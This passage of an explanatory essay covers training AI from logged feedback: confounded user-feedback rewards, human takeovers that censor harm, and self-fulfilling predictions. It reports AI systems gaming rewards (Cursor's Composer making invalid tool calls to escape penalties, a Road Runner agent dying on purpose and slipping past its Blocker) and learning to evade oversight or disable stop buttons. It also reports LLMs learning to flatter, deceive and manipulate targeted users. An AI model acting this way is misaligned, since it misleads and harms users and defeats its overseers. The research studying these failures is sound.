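The method assumes that the confounder's effect adds to the text's effect, and Loghmani built the simulated scores that way, so the simulation suits the method. He also assumes that the remaining error averages zero given the recorded variables. If an unrecorded confounder violated this assumption, subtracting popularity would leave that confounder's effect in the reward.

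A developer needs knowledge from outside the log to decide whether to subtract the effect of popularity. The simulation computes popularity from the headline. Loghmani interprets this as sad events causing both gloomy headlines and large audiences, which makes popularity a confounder. But the same formulas would fit a world in which gloomy wording attracts the audience. Popularity would then be part of the headline's effect, −0.05 would be the correct total effect of sentiment, and subtracting popularity would give the wrong answer.

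### What developers have reported

Several companies have described training language models on feedback from their products. The closest real counterpart to "Happy Monday!" is in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which describes a reward model trained to predict whether users of Meta's chatbot would give a message a heart ("Love") reaction. Only about 0.1% of messages received one. Users often gave hearts as they were ending a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one.

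The team then trained three versions of the chatbot, giving this reward model no weight, a small weight or a larger one. The share of messages containing "bye" was 0.72%, 2.0% and 2.8% respectively, though nobody had deliberately introduced a bias toward goodbyes. Both versions trained for hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the one with the larger weight sometimes said goodbye at every turn.

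Confounding is a plausible explanation. A satisfied user who is about to leave is likely both to receive a goodbye and to give a heart, so goodbyes look valuable even if they don't cause users to give hearts. The reward model's input included up to ten turns of the conversation, which would often have shown whether the user was leaving. As in Loghmani's simulation, including the relevant information in the input was not enough to prevent the error.

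However, the study doesn't prove that goodbyes earn no hearts. In a randomised test, the version with the larger weight received 28% more hearts than the version without it. Much of this could have come from its more cheerful tone, but the test compared whole chatbots and can't separate the effect of tone from that of goodbyes. The reward model also forecast hearts well across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, with a correlation of 0.95 between its average score and the rate of hearts that users gave. A reward model can evidently help developers compare finished chatbots and still produce a bad habit when they train against it.

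Another Meta team found similar problems in its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. Users also rewarded the final answer rather than the clarifying questions before it, even when their reply to one of those questions had made the answer possible. Models of this feedback therefore favoured wordy answers over questions. Rates of positive feedback also differed between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model could score well by recognising the use instead of judging the reply. This is the same problem as in the "affordable" example, with the type of conversation in place of price. The reward models also relied too heavily on the user's mood in earlier turns, which the team calls "confounding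 context".

Nie and colleagues concluded that these signals were unsuitable as direct rewards and used them only to help rank candidate replies for the training data. They cite the failure of their twelfth version as another reason. A reward model trained on user traffic scored that version's replies higher 70.7% of the time, but a measure of how much people used the characters fell by 2.9%. They attribute the failure to overfitting, so it is weaker evidence of confounding than the list of biases.

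They also found that a bad habit can come from something other than the reward. When they removed all emojis from what the reward model saw, the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training, because the language model was copying the style of earlier turns in its prompts. Anyone tracing a habit such as saying "bye" back to user feedback has to allow for this copying.

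Developers' own data processing can also affect the outcome recorded for a text. Cursor, which makes a code editor, turns users' responses into rewards for its coding model, Composer. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the team originally discarded records in which Composer had made an invalid call to a tool, such as a command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because it then received no penalty for failing. The team fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad outcomes. Composer also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written.

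Cursor also tracks whether an edit stays in the user's code. This measure could hide repairs much as the refill data did. For example, a programmer might leave a faulty edit in place and fix the code around it.

Jiang and colleagues on Meta's advertising team reduced confounding by comparing texts that some advertisers had tested for the same ad, with the same image, title and target audience. They built about 7 million pairs from these tests and labelled the text with the higher click rate as better. This kept an ad's price or picture from making its wording look good. They also tried a pointwise reward model, which was worse at ranking similar texts.

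Even within a pair, the two texts may have reached different people in the same target audience, because Facebook's system looks for the best-performing text while the ads are running. The final evaluation was a randomised test with about 35,000 advertisers. Those who got the model trained on clicks had click rates 6.7% higher than those who got a model trained to imitate selected ads, an increase from roughly 3.1% to 3.3%. Training on a log clearly helped here, but the test doesn't show how much the careful pairing contributed, because no group used a model trained without it.

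The best-known failure involving user feedback is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, which made ChatGPT flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the update had focused too much on short-term feedback. A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

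Neither account mentions confounding, and the evidence suggests that the problem was instead treating immediate approval as the thing to maximise. Before the release, OpenAI had run A/B tests with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new model. Random assignment removes the influence of who chose the model, so the most likely explanation is that many people really did prefer the more agreeable answers at the time. If so, correcting the thumbs data for confounding would have left the preference for flattery in place.

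## What does a human takeover hide from the learner, and what does it reveal?

The nurse who phones patients about their refills acts after the reminder system has acted. A safety driver intervenes while the car is still driving, so a crash that she prevents does not appear in the log. Statisticians call an outcome *censored* when something ends the observation before the outcome could occur, so a takeover censors harm. The log does record the takeover, which shows that the driver decided at that moment that the car should not continue.

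### A driver who stops the car 95 times in 100

Suppose a self-driving car can reach its destination by turning left across oncoming traffic or by taking a longer route. It tries each option 1,000 times. One left turn in five would end in a crash if nobody took over, but the safety driver brakes in 95% of left turns, and braking always prevents a crash.

| Choice | Takeovers | Crashes in the log | Crashes without takeovers |
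|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn | 950 of 1,000 | 10 (1%) | 200 (20%) |
| Longer route | 0 of 1,000 | 30 (3%) | 30 (3%) |

In the log, the turn looks a third as dangerous as the longer route, but it is actually nearly seven times as dangerous. The ranking is backwards for the same reason as in the hospital example.

A reward model trained to predict safe arrival scores the turn at 0.99 and the longer route at 0.97. A reward model trained on pairs of journeys, one with the turn and one by the longer route, ranks them the same way. Among pairs in which exactly one journey ended in a crash, the journey with the turn was the safe one in 75%, which gives the turn a lead of 1.1 points under the Bradley–Terry formula. Without takeovers, it would be the safe one in only 11%, and the turn would trail by 2.1 points. Training the car against either reward model teaches it to prefer the turn, and without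 a driver to take over, a fifth of its turns will end in a crash.

A learned value function spreads the error further, to situations where no driver ever took over. Many reinforcement learning methods estimate the value of a situation from the value of the situation that follows it. Once the middle of the turn has a value of 0.99, entering the turning lane looks just as good, and so does any earlier choice that leads there.

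An analyst could look only at the 50 turns that the driver didn't stop. If the driver missed them at random, about 10 would have ended in a crash. That gives the correct estimate of 20%, though with so few cases the plausible range is about 11% to 33%. But a good driver lets a turn go ahead because the gap in the traffic looks wide enough. If that left only one crash among the 50, the crash rate would be 2%, lower than the longer route's 3%. The turns she allowed aren't exchangeable with the ones she stopped unless the log contains whatever she saw. If she had stopped every turn, the log alone would be compatible with any crash rate from 0% to 100%.

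### When interruptions drop out of the learned values

Stopping a system can also make a useful action look less valuable than it is. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. The average reward for an outdoor job falls to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors. A robot that learns from interruptions might also learn to prevent them, for example by disabling the stop button. Deleting the interrupted episodes is likely to introduce another bias.

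Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour, during which some other policy picks its actions. Whether interruptions distort what the robot learns then depends on its learning rule. They compare two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa. Both keep a table with an entry Q(s, a) for the value of each action a in each situation s. Suppose the robot takes action a, receives reward r and arrives in situation s′. The algorithms then move Q(s, a) a little way towards these targets:

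Q-learning: r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), taking the largest entry over all actions a′

Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that the robot takes next

The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If an operator forces the next action, that action enters Sarsa's target, so Sarsa learns values for a robot that people will keep interrupting. Q-learning's target uses the highest entry for s′, whichever action comes next. Interruptions affect how often Q-learning updates each entry, but not the value the entry converges to.

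In a two-state example with γ = 0.5, an agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0.9 per step, worth 1.8 in total, or move to the other state for 1 per step, worth 2. If an operator interrupts it in the other state at least half the time and forces an action that earns nothing, moving is worth at most 1.75. A Sarsa agent then ends up staying where nobody interrupts it, while a Q-learning agent still prefers to move. Sarsa can be fixed with a small change so that, when an operator interrupts, it draws the next action a′ from the agent's own policy instead of using the forced action.

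In the left-turn example, if safe arrival is worth 1 and γ = 1, Sarsa values the middle of the turn at 0.99, which is correct as long as the driver stays. Q-learning values completing the turn at 0.80 and braking at 1.00, so the car learns to brake by itself. That works without the driver, but only if the log records the action the car actually carried out. If the log pairs the car's plan to complete the turn with the result of the driver's braking, the value of completing the turn settles at 0.99, and the theorem does not prevent this error. Consistency fails because the label "complete the turn" covers two different interventions.

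The proof for Q-learning also assumes a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and a description of each state that includes everything relevant to what happens next. The agent must keep trying every action in every state forever. Interruptions therefore cannot be certain at any step, although their probability may approach 1, for instance as 1 − c / log t at step t. This requirement is a form of positivity, and it is hardest to satisfy where takeovers matter most. The car would have to complete the dangerous turn without help an unlimited number of times and recover from every crash.

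Orseau and Armstrong attribute their result to the difference between *off-policy* algorithms such as Q-learning, which can learn about one policy while following another, and *on-policy* algorithms such as Sarsa, which learn about the policy they follow. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that this distinction does not predict which algorithms adapt. The repaired version of Sarsa is still on-policy, yet it converges to the same values as Q-learning. They also extend the Q-learning result to any rule for altering an agent's actions, including rules that depend on the agent's policy.

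Orseau and Armstrong had left open whether developers could easily make policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly, safe to interrupt. Langlois and Everitt find that methods which simply look for the policy with the highest total reward, such as evolution strategies, adapt to interruptions. These methods can favour policies that hide from oversight or avoid triggering a block. But an agent that ignores changes to its actions, learning as though they always take effect, will not learn to avoid damaging its own motors. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026), a study of drones, describes research of this kind as the closest formal model of the overrides it considers.

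### Blocking catastrophes in Atari games

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested whether human takeovers could let an agent learn without causing any catastrophes. The researchers defined a catastrophe in each of three Atari games: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. For about four and a half hours, one of them watched a slowed-down game and replaced every catastrophic action with a safe one. The agent also received a penalty each time, so that a blocked catastrophe did not count as a success.

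The team then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and the Blocker oversaw the agent for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game, while agents with oversight caused none in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, the death rate fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

In Pong, the agent's record stayed clean only because the Blocker stopped every catastrophe it attempted, and it still attempted about one per hundred games. The team traced this to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network loses old lessons while learning new ones. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability it assigned to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3. Agents that were penalized but not blocked also kept causing catastrophes at a low rate. A developer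 who counted only the catastrophes that occurred would have missed the blocked agent's attempts, which were visible in a log of attempts.

In Road Runner, an early Blocker failed after about 16 million frames. The agent could earn more points by dying at the right moment and repeating the easy first level. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but the agent learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker missed this, probably because it looked too different from its training examples. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mislabelled frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

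Human time is the main obstacle to using this method elsewhere, and the safer an agent becomes, the longer a person must watch to find its remaining dangerous actions. In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per frame, saw one catastrophic action in every 166 frames and needed to label 120 such actions, which comes to a little over four hours. An agent that already avoided most catastrophes might attempt one only every 100,000 frames, and collecting 120 examples would then take about 110 days.

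### Replaying takeovers in simulation

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) used simulation to find out what the company's test drivers had prevented, because it could not let cars crash on public roads to learn this. The data cover 6.1 million miles that Waymo's self-driving cars travelled around Phoenix, nearly all with a trained operator at the wheel.

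For each *disengagement*, meaning any event in which a car left automated mode, Waymo ran a simulation with the software the car had been using at the time. The simulation started from the car's recorded position and speed, used its recorded sensor data, and predicted where the car would have gone over the next few seconds. If the predicted path overlapped with the recorded path of another road user, a second model estimated how that person would have braked or swerved in response to the car's predicted path. Waymo counted a simulated contact only if the two still touched.

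There were 20 actual contacts, and the simulations added 27 that operators had avoided, for a total of 47. A log of real contacts would have missed those 27, or 57% of the total. Schwall and colleagues report 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts because two of the real contacts would have been worse without the takeover, and they classify those two by the simulated outcome.

Takeovers also changed which dangers were visible. Of the 16 rear-end contacts, 14 actually happened. In each, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind, which an operator can do little to prevent. Of the 15 angled contacts, which typically happen when vehicles cross or turn at junctions, 14 were simulated. A learner given only the actual contacts would conclude that crossing traffic poses little danger. Five of the eight contacts severe enough to set off an airbag were also simulated.

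The estimates depend on assumptions about how other road users would have reacted. In the most dramatic case, a car was coming the wrong way down a road at night. In the simulation, the Waymo car stopped and the other car hit it at 29 mph, because the team assumed from the circumstances that the other driver was too impaired or tired to swerve. The models also give each road user a single fixed response, although a real driver might have been looking away. Schwall and colleagues accept that some simulated contacts might not have happened on the road, and that some harmless replays might have ended in a collision there. Driverless journeys avoid the problem because there is no operator to take over, but at that time Waymo had only 65,000 such miles, with one contact.

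In simulation, robot developers can instead record a failure first and collect human takeovers afterward. *FailPoint-X* (2026), a benchmark for training robots from human takeovers, restores ten randomly chosen moments from each recorded failure and has an operator take over from each one. Developers can then compare the results with how the episode ended without help, and the operator's choice of moment cannot confound the comparison. But random timing also removes any information about when a person would have wanted to step in.

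### Takeovers as a reward signal

People often find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) builds a training method on this observation. The system's only reward is −1 for the step just before a takeover and 0 for every other step, and it learns to maximise the total. The paper gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. Imitating her would teach a car to slam on the brakes, whereas avoiding takeovers would teach it to stay out of such situations.

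Applying this method to the left-turn log reverses the ranking. The turn now scores −0.95 on average and the longer route scores 0. The learner gets the order right from the same log because it treats the takeover itself as the bad outcome.

In one test, a simulated two-legged walker learned from an expert that could reach only about 20% of a reference score. The expert took over when a separate, better value function gave its action a much higher value than the walker's. RLIF reached 103% of the reference score, compared with 12% for a method that imitates the expert's corrections. When the expert took over at random moments instead, RLIF reached only 19%, so the timing of the takeovers evidently carried much of the information. On a hopping task with a similarly weak expert, however, random takeovers still gave 75%, compared with 108% for well-timed ones, so some of RLIF's success there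 must have come from something other than timing. With a real person supervising, a robot arm fitted a peg into a tight hole every time after six rounds of training, which took about 20 minutes.

A takeover shows the learner what to avoid but not what to do instead. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated lunar lander whose supervisor stops it whenever it descends too fast near the ground. Trained with RLIF, the lander learned to stay away from the ground altogether. If a supervisor stops every action that differs from the best one, only the best policy avoids all takeovers, but if she stops just one bad action in one situation, a great many policies avoid them, including useless ones.

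Pronovost and colleagues add a penalty for departing from an earlier policy that already captures something of the task, such as one trained on demonstrations. With this penalty, the lander landed. The result therefore depends on how good the earlier policy was, since the takeovers contain no information about landing.

*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) aims to get more information from each takeover. The method predicts the next few situations the system would have reached and assumes the person would have made the same correction in each. The system then learns to prefer the person's action to its own in all of them. Predicting further ahead covers more of the dangerous situations, but the assumed preferences become less reliable.

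### What makes people take over?

RLIF attributes a takeover to a single step, and its simulated experts react to single bad actions. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption against about 200,000 recorded steps from eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks. Measured against the best available action, the robot's actions were about as good just before a takeover as at other times. Takeovers differed from other moments in that the robot's progress had stalled or reversed over the preceding steps. Tests with a simulated supervisor based on stalled progress ranked six learning algorithms in the same order as tests with real people. In these tasks, a takeover seems to have signaled that the robot was stuck more than that its last action was dangerous.

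People also take time to react. Sa, Stulov and Bhageria (2026), in *ValueFormer*, trained a mistake detector for a sandwich-making robot using the moments when operators took control. They moved the start of each mistake 1.5 seconds earlier and left out the preceding 3.5 seconds, when it was unclear whether anything had gone wrong yet. Adding these labels to hand-made ones raised the detector's average precision, a score with a maximum of 1, from 0.38 to 0.82. But the test labels also came from takeovers, so the score measures agreement with the operators, who could have been wrong about what counted as a mistake. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) found that longer delays before a takeover led to worse policies in experiments with a simulated humanoid.

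Teegavarapu and colleagues also had to prevent a version of the left-turn error. Their method gives the robot a bonus for the steps in which a person is in control, because human corrections often lead somewhere useful even when clumsy. In ordinary value learning, that bonus would flow back to earlier steps and reinforce the actions that made the person step in. The team therefore keeps two value estimates. The first includes the bonus and guides what the robot tries next, while the second uses only the task reward. Both estimates use this second one for the value of later situations, which confines the bonus to the takeover itself. The method achieved success rates 10–50% higher than competing methods.

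### What a needless takeover means

Some of this work aims to recover the person's values. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026), for example, learns the person's value function by comparing behaviour before and after a takeover. To recover these values, a learner needs some account of how they lead to takeovers.

Suppose a driver takes over whenever the crash risk she perceives, multiplied by how bad she thinks a crash would be, exceeds how bad she thinks stopping would be. Ana and Ben both stop the car when the real risk is 1%. Ana knows the risk and considers a crash 150 times as bad as a stop, so for her continuing is 1.5 times as bad as stopping. Ben considers a crash only 5 times as bad but believes the risk is 30%, which also gives 1.5. If Ben overestimates every small risk thirtyfold, he and Ana will take over in the same situations, and a learner won't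 be able to tell them apart no matter how many takeovers it observes.

The car should learn different things from the two takeovers. Ana would want it to avoid this situation. By Ben's own values, continuing is only as bad as 0.05 stops, so his takeover was a waste, and he would probably agree if he knew the real risk. But RLIF gives both takeovers the same reward, −1.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a much more general version of this. They describe a person by a reward function R, for what the person wants, and a *planner* p, which turns wants into behaviour and includes any biases and mistakes. An observer who knows the behaviour π perfectly can conclude only that p(R) = π. For any reward function, some planner produces the observed behaviour. Ana might want to avoid crashes and be good at it, or she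 might want to crash and consistently fail.

Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behavior doesn't reliably identify what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing both the wants and the competence adds almost nothing to that length, so the explanation that Ana wants to crash is about as simple as the explanation that she doesn't. Some absurd explanations are close to the simplest possible, such as that the person wants nothing and just behaves this way, or that they get a reward for doing whatever they in fact do. A sensible account of someone's biases needs much more detail, which makes the program longer.

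The paper conjectures that sensible accounts are more complex and supports this with informal arguments. Its proofs about simplicity assume a reasonable choice of programming language. But the basic point that behaviour fits any reward function doesn't depend on the conjecture or on that assumption.

People nevertheless judge each other's wishes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. Observation alone cannot supply these beliefs. A developer could ask Ben how likely he thought a crash was, or show him the true risk and see whether he still takes over. Either test could distinguish Ben from Ana, but only if the developer assumes that people report their beliefs honestly or act sensibly on new information. Anyone who infers doctors' priorities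 from the treatments they choose has to make similar assumptions.

Methods that learn from takeovers also make assumptions about when people intervene. Luo and colleagues, for example, assume that people step in more often when the system is acting badly. This assumption can be enough to learn what a supervisor will object to, but not whether she objects because of her values, a false belief or her instructions. Waymo's operators, for instance, receive defensive driving training and are supposed to take over cautiously during testing, so a reward model trained on their takeovers would partly learn the company's testing policy.

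## What happens when the learner's own advice shapes the next round of data?

When doctors follow a risk model, the model influences whom they treat, whereas a safety driver decides for herself when to brake. The doctors' decisions change what happens to patients, and developers then use those patients' records to check the model or train the next version. The model has become part of the logging policy, so it affects the data used to judge its accuracy.

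### A model that looks better as patients do worse

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to give it only to the patients likely to live longest. Researchers train a model on past records to predict six-month survival from tumour growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the hospital stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, and in the example slow-growing ones don't respond at all, so the patients who still get the treatment don't benefit from it.

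Here are some made-up numbers for 1,000 patients of each kind:

| Tumour | Treated before | Alive at six months | Treated after | Alive at six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | All | 600 (60%) | All | 600 (60%) |
| Fast-growing | All | 400 (40%) | None | 200 (20%) |

After the hospital adopts the model, 200 more patients die within six months, but the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71. The AUC rises because the model predicted that patients with fast-growing tumours would do worse than the others, and without treatment that difference is larger. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

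Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model *harmful* to a group if the group's average outcome gets worse once doctors follow the model. They call it *self-fulfilling* if its AUC stays the same or rises after that change. In their set-up, doctors treat a patient when the model's prediction is above a threshold. The model uses one feature with two values, such as fast and slow growth. Doctors treated everyone or no one before they had the model, and they treat only one of the two groups once they follow it. The mix of patients stays the same.

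Under these assumptions, care changes for only one group. Suppose that doctors now treat the patients with the better predicted survival, and that treatment doesn't lower survival in either group. Then either the group with the lower prediction loses the treatment or the group with the higher prediction gains it. Any effect on survival makes the outcomes match the model's ranking more closely, so the AUC cannot fall, provided that each group has both survivors and deaths. This holds however accurate the model was on past data. The harm occurs when the group with the lower prediction loses a treatment that worked.

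In simulations with ordinary treatment effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1. Some of these models appeared even when the treatment helped one group and hurt the other.

### When a falling AUC is good news

A hospital that relies on the AUC may also withdraw a model that is saving lives. Suppose 1,000 high-risk people have a 30% chance of a heart attack, another 1,000 have a 10% chance, and nobody takes a preventive drug. A model leads doctors to give the drug to the high-risk group, which halves that group's risk and prevents 150 heart attacks. The model's AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56 because the two groups' outcomes are now more alike.

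Under the same assumptions, the meaning of a change in AUC depends on whom doctors treated before and whom they treat now:

| Doctors now treat | Doctors used to treat | A rise in AUC means | A fall in AUC means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good outlook | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good outlook | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a bad outlook | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
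| Patients with a bad outlook | No one | Harm | Benefit |

Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer this as a way to check afterwards whether a model did harm, and don't recommend it for evaluating new models. It also doesn't cover hospitals that already treated some patients and not others, which is probably the usual situation.

Monitoring *calibration* doesn't solve the problem. A model is calibrated if, for example, 40% of patients with a predicted 40% chance of survival do survive. A calibration check would flag the radiotherapy model, which predicts 40% survival for a group in which only 20% now survive. But it would also flag the heart attack model, which predicts a 30% risk for people whose risk is now 15%.

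Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, then in each group either doctors' treatment decisions stayed the same or the treatment had no effect on the outcome. This is because the model gives each group a fixed prediction, which can be right both times only if the group's outcomes didn't change. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions.

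That conclusion is too strong if the outcome leaves out something patients care about. If the hospital stopped irradiating slow-growing tumours because of the model's predictions, the model would stay calibrated for survival and 1,000 people would be spared the side effects. With more than two kinds of patient, harm to some could also cancel out benefits to others who had the same prediction, and checking calibration would reveal neither.

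The US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency call for monitoring models after deployment, but van Amsterdam and colleagues object that this guidance concentrates on predictive performance. They want hospitals to look at treatment decisions and patient outcomes instead. However, other changes over the same period can distort a comparison of before and after deployment. They think the best test is to randomise which caregivers have the model, much as the pneumonia team suggested.

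### Retraining on the results

When a model's performance drops, developers often retrain it on recent records. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) uses the term *performative bias* for the bias that the previous model leaves in those records.

If researchers retrain the radiotherapy model, it learns that 20% of patients with fast-growing tumours survive. That figure is now correct, so the hospital keeps withholding radiotherapy from them and next year's records look the same. The new records don't show that 40% would survive with radiotherapy.

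The heart attack model, by contrast, predicts a 15% risk for the high-risk group after retraining. If doctors prescribe the drug only above 20%, they stop prescribing it and the risk returns to 30%. The next version predicts 30%, so doctors start prescribing again, and the cycle repeats.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of predictions that influence what they predict, which they call *performative*. For example, a bank may charge a loan applicant more interest because its model rates her as risky, and the higher payments make her more likely to default. They write D(θ) for the data that result when people act on a model with parameters θ, and ℓ(Z; θ) for the model's error on a record Z. The model's *performative risk* is its average error on the data it brings about:

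PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

A model is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower average error on the data that results from using the first one. Retraining on that data then returns the same model. The retrained radiotherapy model is stable, but the heart attack model has no stable version as long as doctors use the 20% threshold.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if the error function is smooth and strongly convex (roughly bowl-shaped) and a small change to the model changes the data only slightly. Treatment thresholds violate the last condition because a small change in a prediction can change the treatment. If the threshold is 20%, for example, moving a prediction from 19% to 21% changes the care of everyone who receives it.

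A stable model can still be bad, because the definition of stability compares it with other models only on data that it helped to produce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field, liken stable points to echo chambers, in which people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs. Suppose the hospital gives radiotherapy only to patients whose predicted survival is above 50%. Another model that gave patients with fast-growing tumours a 60% chance of survival would fit the hospital's current records badly. But if the hospital adopted that model, these patients would get radiotherapy again and 200 more of them would live.

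The model with the lowest performative risk isn't necessarily good for people either. The retrained radiotherapy model has an average squared error of 0.20, against 0.26 for the alternative that saves lives, because deaths are easier to predict when nobody treats the patients.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to lower performative risk. A model can *learn* to predict the world as it is, or *steer* the world towards outcomes that are easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues give a simple example with a biased coin. A feature x is either +1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability 1/2 + θx, and the real probability depends partly on that prediction:

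P(heads) = 1/2 + μx + εθx

The stable model has θ = μ / (1 − ε), and the model with the lowest performative risk has θ = μ / (1 − 2ε). With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, the stable model predicts 64% heads when x = +1, and 64% of the flips come up heads. The other model predicts 75%, but only 67.5% come up heads. Its squared error is still slightly lower, at 0.225 against 0.230, because its exaggerated prediction moves the flips further from an even split.

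Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a predictor can be perfectly calibrated on the outcomes it causes, and therefore stable, yet still have the highest performative risk of all the alternatives.

If developers counted deaths instead of prediction errors in the loss, the rival radiotherapy model would have the lower loss. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) points out that a loss can encourage good outcomes as well as accurate predictions. But to minimise such a loss, developers have to know what would happen under models that nobody has deployed, and existing methods make strong assumptions about how outcomes respond to predictions.

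### When the advice changes what people want

Survival is a good outcome whatever the radiotherapy model predicts. A recommender system or a chatbot may change the standard by which people judge it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* adapts the usual mathematical description of reinforcement learning to allow for this. Normally there is a set of situations s, a set of actions a, and one fixed reward function. The paper adds the person's *cognitive state*, also written θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state has its own reward function R_θ, and an action can affect the person's next state as well as the next situation:

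T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability of moving to situation s′ and cognitive state θ′ after action a.

In the paper's main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob would initially score a conspiracy theory at −100, but seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each further one at +100. If doing nothing scores 0, showing him three earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that maximises Bob's total score will convert him whenever it has at least three steps. Bob rates sincerely throughout, and there is no confounder to correct for. Retraining may not help, because the converted Bob will ask for more conspiracy theories.

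The paper compares eight objectives that a developer might choose:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Can reward converting Bob |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to everything | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in early preferences, including bad ones |
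| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on improvements that the AI could bring about |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the AI must leave preferences to develop as they would without it | May allow little beyond doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's at the next step only | Limits what the AI can do, and still permits clickbait |
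| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen as correct | Someone has to choose |
| ParetoUD | Every possible version, each of which must find the AI at least as good as doing nothing | May allow only doing nothing |

Some of these resemble current practice. Recommenders trained to maximise clicks use something like real-time reward. When annotators rate an answer after reading it, their ratings are closer to final reward, since the answer may already have flattered or misled them.

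Using initial reward means the AI gains nothing by making a person easier to please, but it can still serve that person badly. In a case the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves his initial preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he becomes.

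Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't reliably help. Under real-time reward, a system that looks only one step ahead has no incentive to convert Bob, but it may serve clickbait that gets a click now and loses the user's trust later. Planning further ahead discourages clickbait but gives the system an incentive to convert Bob.

### Evidence from users and simulations

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users wondered whether to try something harmful. Those who tried it had a good experience, which could raise their later ratings. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks and talk users into it. In simulated therapy sessions, it learned to encourage harmful habits in users who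 would reward this, even when they made up only 2% of the total, and to behave normally with the others. On standard tests for flattery and toxicity, the trained models often scored no worse than before. But the researchers had built these weaknesses into the simulated users, so the results don't show how many real people would reward such behaviour.

A randomised trial provides better evidence that chatbots can change what real people want. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more or less inclined to befriend the user, and assigned the versions at random.

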